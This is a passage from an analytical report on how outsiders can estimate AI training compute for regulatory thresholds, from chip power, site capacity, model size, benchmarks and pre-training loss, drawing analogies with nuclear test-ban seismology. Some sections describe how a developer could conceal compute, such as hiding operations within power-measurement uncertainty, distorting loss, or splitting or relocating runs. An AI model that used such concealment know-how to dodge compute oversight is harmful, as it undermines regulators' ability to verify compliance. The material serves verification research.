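The estimate is much weaker if the operator is trying to hide something. Suppose the operator declares 16-bit work that takes up 42% of an A100's peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.31 × 10^14. At the highest plausible energy per operation this work needs 143 watts more than at the lowest. Uncertainty about the idle power adds another 41 watts. The operator could therefore use up to 184 watts for other work without exceeding what the declaration could explain. The cheapest operations on the chip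 take 0.51 picojoules each, so the number of hidden operations per second could be as high as

184 watts ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² joules) = 3.6 × 10^14

That is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The share can exceed one because the chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which the hidden work would use. This is a theoretical maximum, and the operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. In a trial, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while keeping the energy reading consistent with the declared work.

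Extra information can reduce the maximum to 0.059. For this, inspectors would have to repeat the declared work on their own hardware and know the monitored chip's clock speed, which they have no usable way to determine yet. They would also have to assume that any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two realistic AI calculations that Kimpson and colleagues measured, and that the chip's idle power stays within a narrower range. Without the clock speed, the maximum stays at about one even if they repeat the work.

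Even a share of 0.059 could be a lot of computation at a large site. For 26,000 H100s running for 90 days, it would come to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. But nobody has extended the calculation from one chip to a whole building, where the operator also chooses how to divide the work among the chips, so it is unknown whether the same share applies.

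## From a site's capacity to the size of one run

Compute thresholds apply to single models, while satellite images give at best the computing capacity of a whole site. To get from one to the other, an analyst can take the European Commission's hardware formula and add a term for the share of the site that the run uses:

C = N × H × U × L × S

As before, H is the peak speed of one chip, U the utilisation and L the length of the run in seconds. N is now the number of chips at the whole site, and S is the share of them used for training, averaged over the run.

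An outside observer can estimate N × H, the capacity that Epoch AI expresses in H100-equivalents (H100e). The observer can sometimes measure L too, because a power meter may record when a large run starts and stops. U and S are much harder to estimate because neither heat nor electrical load shows them directly, so the analyst has to take U from experience with other runs and S from what is known about the company's business.

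### 10^26 FLOP at Google Omaha

Epoch AI estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha has a capacity of 199,000 H100e and an IT power of 237 MW. At 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e, its peak speed is 3.94 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the whole site worked on one run at 30% utilisation, it would perform 1.18 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 ÷ (1.18 × 10^20) = 850,000 seconds, or 9.8 days

At full IT power, the computers would use 237 MW × 9.8 days × 24 hours, or about 56 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The same run would take 14.7 days and 84 GWh at 20% utilisation, or 7.3 days and 42 GWh at 40%.

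These utilisations are plausible but uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. The Commission's worked example uses 50%, which would shorten the Omaha run to six days.

The calculation also assumes that the run uses 8-bit numbers and that the third building is operating. With 16-bit numbers, the chips would be about half as fast, so the run would take about twice as long. The third building looked almost complete in the latest image, from May 2026, and Epoch AI assumed it would open by the end of June. Without it, the site has 88,000 H100e, and the run would take 22 days at 30% utilisation.

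At 9.8 days each, the site could complete about 37 such runs a year. It could also complete none and would look the same in satellite photographs if it were used all year to answer users' requests, run small experiments or serve Google's cloud customers.

### Capacity as an upper limit

Capacity therefore limits how large a run can be, but doesn't show how large any actual run was. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, the Omaha site could perform at most 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If the estimate of its IT power were too low by a factor of 1.7, the limit would be 2.1 × 10^27. Both limits are far above California's threshold of 10^26, so the site's capacity can't show that a developer using it stayed below the threshold.

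The limit is more useful for small sites. To perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a site needs about 16,000 H100e. A site with 1,000 H100e would need about four years. An inspector who knew that a site had only 1,000 H100e could be confident that no run of that size had been done entirely there. But outside observers know least about small sites. Epoch AI says there are many data centres below 100 MW, and it is more likely to miss these than large ones. At Omaha's ratio of computing capacity to power, a site with 16,000 H100e would fall in this group, because it would need only about 19 MW.

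A leading company's computing capacity can far exceed what it uses for one training run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had access to 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. At 30% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 39 hours. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

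A bigger budget also doesn't always mean a bigger run. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development (R&D) was growing from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who assumed that the size of the run grew with the company's capacity would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5's was larger.

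### How developers divide their compute

Experiments account for much of the difference. Before the final run, which produces the released model, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. The Commission's rules leave out failed experiments, so a large part of R&D compute may not count toward any model's total.

Investor documents and press reports give spending figures for a few companies. Epoch AI used documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. The figures for the last quarter were projections, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI had spread its research costs over several years. Denain and Wu compared R&D spending with the estimated cost of final runs at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax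 and Z.ai. Epoch AI also gives R&D and inference spending for the two Chinese companies and for Anthropic.

| Company and period | R&D share of spending on R&D and inference compute | Final runs' share of R&D compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | not known |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | 12.3% |

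The figures in the last column cover slightly different periods from those in the first. Multiplying OpenAI's two percentages suggests that all its final runs together took about 7% of its compute spending.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP could differ. Denain and Wu point out that experiments usually achieve lower utilisation than final runs, because chips stand idle between jobs or while somebody fixes a fault. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

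More recent figures for Anthropic are less detailed. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for R&D. Serving customers took less than a third, according to an estimate reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic also published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That is a share of compute by purpose, so it doesn't help an outsider work out the size of a run.

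Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). That is reasonable for total compute, since chips and power supplies are hard to hide from a determined auditor. How a company divides that total is much harder to check without its records.

### Who uses a site

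An analyst has to know which company uses a site before applying that company's figures to it. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the user of the Omaha site, but marks the entry "speculative". Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said about half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Some of that compute runs DeepMind's models for business customers, and some goes to outside companies that rent chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's work used 46% of Google's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 32 to 67%.

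Meta presents a similar problem, because it also uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI estimates that the company's frontier laboratory gets between 33% and 80% of Meta's own working chips, and calls this range rough. These estimates are for whole companies, and the share at any one site could be far from the average.

Other developers rent most of their capacity. OpenAI has used chips belonging to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Epoch AI notes that SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. The company named on a building may therefore not be the developer using the chips inside. The contracts for a given site are often secret.

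Sometimes it is fairly clear who uses a site. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier, as the press has widely reported. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e, and presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user. But even a site with one known customer can run many jobs.

Many large sites may have no connection with the leading developers. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025, and found that the leading developers together used no more than half of the world's total.

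Company-wide averages are also little help in working out where a company does its final runs. Suppose a run at Omaha lasts 90 days at 30% utilisation. If it uses 7% of the site, the same as the share of OpenAI's spending that went to final runs, it takes 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold. If the company has moved its other work elsewhere and the run uses the whole site, it takes 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about nine times the threshold.

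### Which error matters most

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows how well an analyst can estimate the size of a training run when the site and the user are both known. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and from another group's estimate. Its estimate was 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentile for each range). Epoch AI based its cost estimate on these figures because it had better evidence for them than for the number of FLOP.

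If the two errors are independent and lognormal, there is an 80% chance that the run took between about 110 and 320 million chip-hours. The factor of uncertainty is about 2.3 at the usual 95% confidence level, before allowing for utilisation.

For an unfamiliar site, all five terms are uncertain. Seismologists could reduce their error by averaging several measurements of the same yield. Here the analyst multiplies estimates of different quantities, so each one adds to the error. The table assumes these factors of uncertainty:

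- IT power has a factor of 1.7, which is Epoch AI's figure converted to 95% of cases.
- Computing speed per megawatt, which depends on the type of chip, has a factor of 1.5. This is a guess, and at Omaha the third building has 2.3 times the capacity of the second for the same power.
- Utilisation has a factor of 1.9, from Denain and Wu's range for pre-training.
- Duration has a factor of 1.6, from the range for GPT-4.5.
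- The share of the site has a factor of 3.8, which covers everything from 7% to 100%.

If the errors are independent, the combined error on a logarithmic scale is

√(0.230² + 0.176² + 0.279² + 0.204² + 0.580²) = 0.735

The total factor of uncertainty is 10^0.735, or 5.4. The last column shows how much it would fall if the analyst knew one of the terms exactly.

| Term | Assumed factor | Total factor if this term were exact |
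|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Computing speed per megawatt | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| Utilisation | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Duration | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Share of the site | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The largest source of error is the share of the site that the run used. Knowing that share would nearly halve the total error factor, while measuring the site's power perfectly would barely improve the estimate. With all five errors, if the central estimate is 10^26 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, a factor of about 5 in either direction. The acoustic formula that the US Air Force used in 1956 was more precise, with a factor of about 3.6.

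The factor of 5.4 understates the uncertainty because it assumes that a large run took place. If the site did no training, the share is zero, and no factor of uncertainty around a positive estimate includes zero. The result also depends on the assumed factors, but the share would remain the largest source of error even if it ranged only from 20 to 100%, a factor of 2.2 either way.

### Reinforcement learning

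Most of the calculation so far treats a training run as pre-training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from, which developers call rollouts.

Writing a rollout is the same kind of computation as answering a user's request. For a standard dense model, writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while training on that token takes about six. If the developer trains on every rollout once, writing the rollouts accounts for 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or a quarter of the FLOP.

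Writing rollouts takes up a much larger share of the time than of the operations, because chips usually achieve lower utilisation when they generate text. If they reach 5% while writing and 30% while training, dividing each stage's operations by its utilisation gives relative times of 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 for writing and 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 for training. The chips then spend two-thirds of their time on work that resembles inference. If the developer discards three-quarters of the rollouts before training, the fraction rises to almost nine-tenths.

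This lowers the average utilisation, and nobody outside knows by how much. Denain and Wu put utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20% in their main text, but at 1 to 10% in the appendix. The whole Omaha site would take 15 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at 20% utilisation, and 294 days at 1%.

An analyst who applied the pre-training utilisation rate to the whole run would overestimate its compute. Suppose the site spends 30 days on pre-training at 30% utilisation and then 30 days on reinforcement learning at 5%. The two stages use 3.1 × 10^26 and 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a total of about 3.6 × 10^26. Assuming 30% for all 60 days gives 6.1 × 10^26, about 1.7 times the actual total.

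The opposite mistake is to leave out reinforcement learning because it looks like inference. A power meter that detects training by the rhythm of its power draw may miss the periods when the model is generating text, since inference lacks that rhythm. The amount of compute missed would depend on the model. For OpenAI's early reasoning models of 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1 and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. At 1% the omission would hardly matter, but at 30% it could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

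Company accounts of compute use can list reinforcement learning rollouts as inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute. Their proposal puts rollouts under "internal inference", together with evaluations and the company's own coding assistants. California's law counts reinforcement learning toward a model's training compute, so a regulator could not calculate that total by adding up only the workloads labelled as training.

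Dean and Larsen also want companies to report separately any work for customers that is later used in training. A developer may answer a user's question today and train a model on the answer next month. A sensor could at best record that the chips were doing inference, because the developer might not yet have decided what to do with the text.

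## Estimating compute from the finished model

A site may do other work during a training run, which makes it hard to tell how much of its capacity went into that run. But a finished model's size and abilities come from its own training, so analysts can work back from the model to its training, much as the Bethe panel worked back from debris to a bomb.

A developer can keep a finished model private, whereas the Soviet government could not stop the wind from carrying test debris abroad. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, a chart that Anthropic published in December showed unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's internal index of general ability, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

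A model's abilities also reveal less about its training compute than debris does about a bomb's fission. A kiloton of fission yield takes about the same number of fissions in any country and any year, but developers can reach the same ability with very different amounts of computation.

### Counting parameters and tokens

The most direct method is the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, which needs the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Meta released the parameters of its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. There are 405 billion of them, and Meta said it had trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

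6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's upper threshold and well below California's.

Anyone can count the parameters in the released files, but the files contain no record of how many tokens Meta used. If a developer reported only half its tokens, the estimate would be half the true figure, and nothing in the files would show the error. The token count also has to include repeats, so a developer that goes through 5 trillion tokens three times has trained on 15 trillion.

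The formula itself is approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through the original Transformer of 2017, the design from which today's language models descend. It had about 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding up the operations layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in the tables where the model looks up each word, a step that takes almost no arithmetic. In a much larger model, these tables are usually a small share of the total.

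Many large models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only some of the parameters, called the active parameters, process each token. For these models, P must be the number of active parameters.

Epoch AI prefers this method to the hardware formula because the method needs no guess about utilisation. When a developer has reported the size, data and compute, Epoch AI rates the record "confident", meaning it expects the true values to be within a factor of 3 in 90% of cases. It records fine-tuning separately, so its main figure for a model can be lower than the total under California's law, which includes fine-tuning.

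### Inferring size from price, speed and knowledge

Leading developers often keep the size of their models secret, but their prices give a clue. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. An analyst can take the price of a million tokens, subtract an assumed profit and work out how much chip time the rest would buy. That chip time limits how many active parameters the model can have. The speed at which the model writes is also a clue, because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory as they write, which takes longer for a larger model.

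Both clues depend on which chips the company uses and how many requests it handles at once. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates that this makes the model's size uncertain by a factor of 2 or more, and proposes testing the model's factual knowledge instead. A parameter can store only a limited amount of information, so a model needs more parameters to store a larger number of obscure facts. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The paper calibrates it on 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

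The method was tested by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The prediction was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%, so the usual 95% range must extend beyond a factor of 3. This is a fair test for open models, but analysts want to use the method on closed models, whose developers may train them differently.

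*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how much well-known text it has memorised. The analyst submits fragments of these texts and records how often the model predicts the next token correctly. Larger models memorise more, so the results give a cautious lower bound on size. A lower bound could help enforcement by showing that a model exceeds a limit, whereas a site's capacity can only show that a run stayed below one. To get a lower bound on compute, the analyst would also need to know the minimum number of tokens the model was trained on.

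Another drawback of knowledge tests is that, in mixture-of-experts models, knowledge follows the total number of parameters more closely than the active number, meaning those used for any one token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that the total accounts for 67% of the variation and the active number for 41%. The compute formula uses the active number, so if a model has eight times as many total parameters as active ones, an analyst who enters the total will overestimate its training compute eightfold.

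None of these methods gives the number of training tokens, so analysts usually assume a ratio of tokens to parameters. The token estimate then rises in proportion to the parameter count, and the compute estimate rises with the square of the parameter count. If the parameter count is off by a factor of 1.48, the compute estimate is off by a factor of 2.2, and a factor of 3 becomes 9, not counting any error in the assumed ratio.

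### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

An analyst can estimate a model's training compute without using its size, from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, Epoch AI plots the scores of models whose training compute is known against that compute and fits an S-shaped curve. It then finds the amount of compute at which the curve matches the score of the model being assessed. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of a model's particular strengths and weaknesses on the estimate.

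Benchmark scores change slowly with compute, which makes the estimates imprecise. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP. A score 3 points too high raises the compute estimate by a factor of 10^(3/12), or about 1.8. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, scores stop rising with compute and can no longer be used to estimate it.

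Epoch AI uses the same confidence ratings for all its compute estimates, including those from benchmarks. The two ratings below "confident" are "likely", which means the true figure should be within a factor of 10 of the estimate in 90% of cases, and "speculative", which widens that to a factor of 31. Epoch rates its GPT-4 estimate speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP covers a range from about 3 × 10^24, below the EU's upper threshold, to about 3 × 10^27, far above California's.

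### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outside analysts seldom learn how accurate their estimates were, but Kaplan gave them a partial check on 4 December 2026. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, many with considerably less. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed on the social network X that the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training.

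In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates for several Claude models, explained where his own might have gone wrong. He had guessed that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That follows from his assumptions of 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov thought 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter were more likely, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model roughly halves the estimate, because a model with fewer parameters needs less compute per token and, at a given ratio of tokens to parameters, trains on fewer tokens. The lower ratio halves the estimate again.

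Nesov's size estimate changed partly because he reinterpreted Anthropic's prices. He had assumed that the chips answering users' requests achieved 60 to 70% of their peak performance, and lowered this to perhaps 40%. At lower utilisation each token takes more chip time, so a smaller model is enough to explain the same price. He also guessed that Anthropic had trained in 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers. Nesov chose the new figures to fit Kaplan's statement, so they do not independently support it.

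Kaplan's statement may leave out Anthropic's largest models. It covers "most" of the year's releases, and Nesov considers it consistent with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks it applies to Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. Outside guesses of about 10^27 FLOP for Mythos could therefore still be right. The statement doesn't cover the three unreleased models.

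Analysts can use the disclosure to detect a bias in outside estimates, but not to measure its size. If Opus 4.8 is one of the models below the limit, an estimate of 3 × 10^26 was at least three times too high, and 15 times too high if the true figure was 2 × 10^25. To calculate a correction, analysts would need an exact figure for a named model, as seismologists needed the yield of a particular explosion.

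The same bias may affect counts of large models. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. It projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 by extending the trend. If outsiders have overestimated other developers' training compute as they did Anthropic's, the true number will be lower.

### How better algorithms bias the estimates

Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Developers find better model designs, training methods and data, so each new generation needs less computation to reach a given level of ability. An analyst who estimates a new model's compute by comparing its scores with those of older models will therefore overestimate it.

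Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, and related that scale to training compute:

A = k × ln C + b

A is the model's ability, C its training compute and ln the natural logarithm. The constant k is the amount by which ability rises with more compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each family with the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

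e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = 5.9

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a certain ability, and another developer matches it a year later. At the average rate of progress, the second model needs about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. An analyst who uses the first model as the reference will estimate 10^26 FLOP for the second, about six times too much.

The correction is very uncertain. The central estimates from the three Llama families range from a factor of 4 to 20 per year, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. In the example, the second model's true compute could be between 2 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

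Estimates that assume an average rate of algorithmic progress can also be wrong when methods change suddenly. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and GPT-5, at its "high" setting, scores 2.65. If algorithms had not improved between the two, the difference would mean that GPT-5 took e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or 28 times, as much training compute. The models came out about half a year apart, and allowing for that much progress at the average rate reduces the ratio to about 12. Yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

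Part of the explanation is that GPT-5 is a reasoning model, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Ho and colleagues consider such models a notable algorithmic improvement. A reasoning model can also do more computation for each answer, which raises its scores without adding to training compute.

Testing a model on more benchmarks would not remove this bias, just as recording a Kazakh explosion at more stations did not correct for the hot rock under Nevada. The rock stayed the same, so one good calibration could serve for decades, but a relation between ability and compute goes out of date within months because algorithms keep improving. Epoch AI limits the problem by comparing a model only with others of similar efficiency. For leading models from 2024, it used models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The method needs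 recent models whose compute is public, and those may not include the most efficient ones.

Algorithmic progress does not explain every overestimate. Nesov worked from prices and assumed ratios rather than benchmark scores, so his figure could have been wrong for the reasons he gave even without algorithmic progress. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that the relation between factual knowledge and model size held across generations of models, which suggests that better algorithms bias size estimates based on factual knowledge less than those based on general ability.

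### Pre-training loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published another measure, pre-training loss, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not affect this loss, so it might seem a better guide to compute than benchmark scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of ability.

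However, the relation between loss and compute can change as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. On the paper's logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as far in nine months as it would in five years at the old one. More compute, better algorithms and better training data could all have contributed. An analyst who used the relation from before 2026 would attribute the whole fall to compute.

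Outsiders would also have to rely on the developer for the measurement, because it requires the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Companies that sell access to their models normally offer only the finished version.

Developers could also manipulate loss if a limit depended on it. 机器之心 summarises Kaplan's warning that a developer could make a model's loss look worse, for example by changing how it ends pre-training, without making the finished product less capable. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would give up little by doing this.

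### Distillation

Developers can also train a "student" model on the output of a more capable "teacher", a technique called distillation. The student can reach an ability that would have taken much more compute to learn from ordinary text, so its benchmark scores partly reflect the compute that went into the teacher. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out when they estimated algorithmic progress, because the teacher's compute could distort the relation between compute and performance.

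Suppose a teacher model with a trillion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a student model with 100 billion active parameters on that text takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, at six operations per parameter for each token. Generating the text therefore takes more than three times as much computation as training the student.

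An outsider who knew the student's size and token count would calculate 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. But if the developer generated the training text privately for this purpose, the computation used to generate it also counts under the European Commission's rules, and the total is 2.6 × 10^25. The computation that trained the teacher does not count in either case. An estimate from benchmark scores could be higher than both figures, and the analyst could not tell from the scores alone whether the cause was distillation or better algorithms.

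Two models that give the same wrong answers about obscure facts are likely to be related. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that such agreement can distinguish models that share parameters, models that share a base but had different later training, and models trained independently. The Bethe panel made a similar comparison when it recognised some of the 1961 devices as closely related to bombs from 1957 and 1958.

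Knowing that two models are related can help an analyst decide which earlier computation to count. If a developer continues training an older model, Epoch AI includes the older model's pre-training. If the new model only learned from the older one's output, the Commission leaves out the older model's training. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos. If it did, its total compute could be below 10^26 FLOP even though some of its ability came from a much larger run.

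## Concealment: muffled explosions, undeclared sites and split runs

The methods described so far work best when nobody is trying to defeat them. A state can weaken the seismic waves from a secret nuclear test at their source. Similarly, to hide a training run, a developer can use an unmonitored building or divide the work among several buildings.

### Muffling an explosion

A bomb that explodes in close contact with rock crushes the nearby rock and pushes the rock beyond it outward. A tester can weaken the resulting seismic waves by digging a large cavity and firing the bomb in the middle, a method known as decoupling. The hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it pushes on them with less force. If the cavity is large enough, the walls flex and spring back instead of breaking. The Office of Technology Assessment calls such an explosion "fully decoupled".

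The pressure on the walls depends on the yield divided by the cavity's volume, so ten times the yield needs ten times the volume. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives a radius of about 20 metres for 1 kt. A 10 kt test would need a radius of about 43 metres, and the tester would have to remove about 700,000 tonnes of salt without attracting attention.

Albert Latter, the physicist who rejected the Soviet account of the 1960 explosion in Kyrgyzstan, had calculated in 1959 that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300. The United States tested the idea with two nuclear explosions in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. In October 1964 it fired Salmon, a 5.3 kt device, in solid salt. The explosion left a cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. In December 1966 it fired Sterling, a 0.38 kt device, in that cavity. The cavity was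 large enough, since the minimum radius for Sterling under Kitov's rule was 14.5 metres.

The waves from both explosions travelled through the same rock to distant seismometers, which made them easy to compare. Sterling had a fourteenth of Salmon's yield. After allowing for that, seismologists found that the cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, so Sterling's 380 tons looked like 5 or 6 tons. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences gave 70 as the largest reduction on record.

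Most cavities would muffle an explosion less. The 2012 report put the reduction at a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, and Kitov, using chemical explosions, gives 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities. The Office of Technology Assessment also expected a cavity to weaken fast vibrations by a factor of only 7 to 10. But those vibrations fade with distance, so recording them may require seismometers inside the country.

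A tester also takes a risk, because nobody can be sure in advance how well a particular cavity will muffle the explosion. Kitov adds that vaporised material can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, so a test that seismometers missed might still leave debris on an air filter. Thick salt seals in the material better than hard rock does.

### Detection limits by yield

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismometers outside the Soviet Union could identify explosions there down to about 1 kt if the country didn't try to conceal them. The possibility of decoupling raised that limit.

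Above 10 kt, the Office was still highly confident that monitoring from outside would work. It did not think anyone could secretly build a cavity large and strong enough for such a test. Even if somebody did, seismometers would have a good chance of detecting the explosion, since a 10 kt test with its signal reduced by a factor of 70 would still look like an explosion of about 140 tons.

A tester with enough money and determination could probably build a cavity in salt to muffle an explosion of 1 to 10 kt. Monitoring would therefore require seismometers throughout the Soviet Union, especially near salt deposits, and rules about large chemical explosions. Most experts thought these measures would let them monitor a limit of about 5 kt, but individual opinions ranged from 1 to 10 kt. They disagreed about what the Soviet Union would accept, how much high-frequency seismic waves would help, and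 how much confidence was enough.

Below 1 or 2 kt, a tester could also use granite, loose sediment or layered salt. A dense network inside the country might detect the explosion, but no method available in 1988 could confidently distinguish it from the many small earthquakes and mine blasts of similar strength.

Other kinds of concealment worried the Office less. A tester might fire a bomb just after a large earthquake so that the earthquake's waves would hide the bomb's. A Norwegian station once recorded waves from a Soviet test of about half a kiloton, which arrived a minute after those from an earthquake. The test was invisible on the ordinary recording but stood out when analysts filtered out the slow vibrations. The Office no longer considered this method credible for tests above 5 to 10 kilotons.

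Mine blasts offer better cover for a muffled test. Chemical explosions of 1 to 10 kt took place less than once a year, and miners usually split such large charges into bursts about 0.2 seconds apart, which leaves a recognisable pattern. But a nuclear test of a few kilotons in a cavity can produce a signal as weak as that of a smaller, much more common blast. The Office's answer was to require advance notice of large chemical explosions, with an option to inspect them.

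### Three inspections or seven

The limits were much higher in the early 1960s, when seismologists had fewer instruments and less experience of telling explosions from earthquakes. Every year they recorded some Soviet events they could not classify. The United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to some of these sites to look for evidence of a nuclear test, such as drilling equipment or radioactive gas.

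In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year. The United States had been asking for eight to ten, and lowered its request to seven in early 1963. The Soviet government regarded inspections as a cover for spying and would not accept more than three.

How much the difference mattered depended on the number of unidentified events. Suppose there were 50 a year, one of which was a secret test. If inspectors chose at random, three inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching the right place, and seven a 14% chance. With five secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 28% with three inspections and 55% with seven. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but they would also have to find the exact spot, and the location estimated from seismic data might be off by several kilometres.

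Decoupling made any fixed number of inspections less useful. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. A signal 70 times weaker is about 1.85 units lower, so analysts would have to distinguish the muffled test from about 70 times as many earthquakes. If the signal was too weak to record, inspectors would not know where to go. In 1963 American officials knew of this danger only from theory and experiments with chemical explosives, because the Salmon and Sterling tests had not yet taken place.

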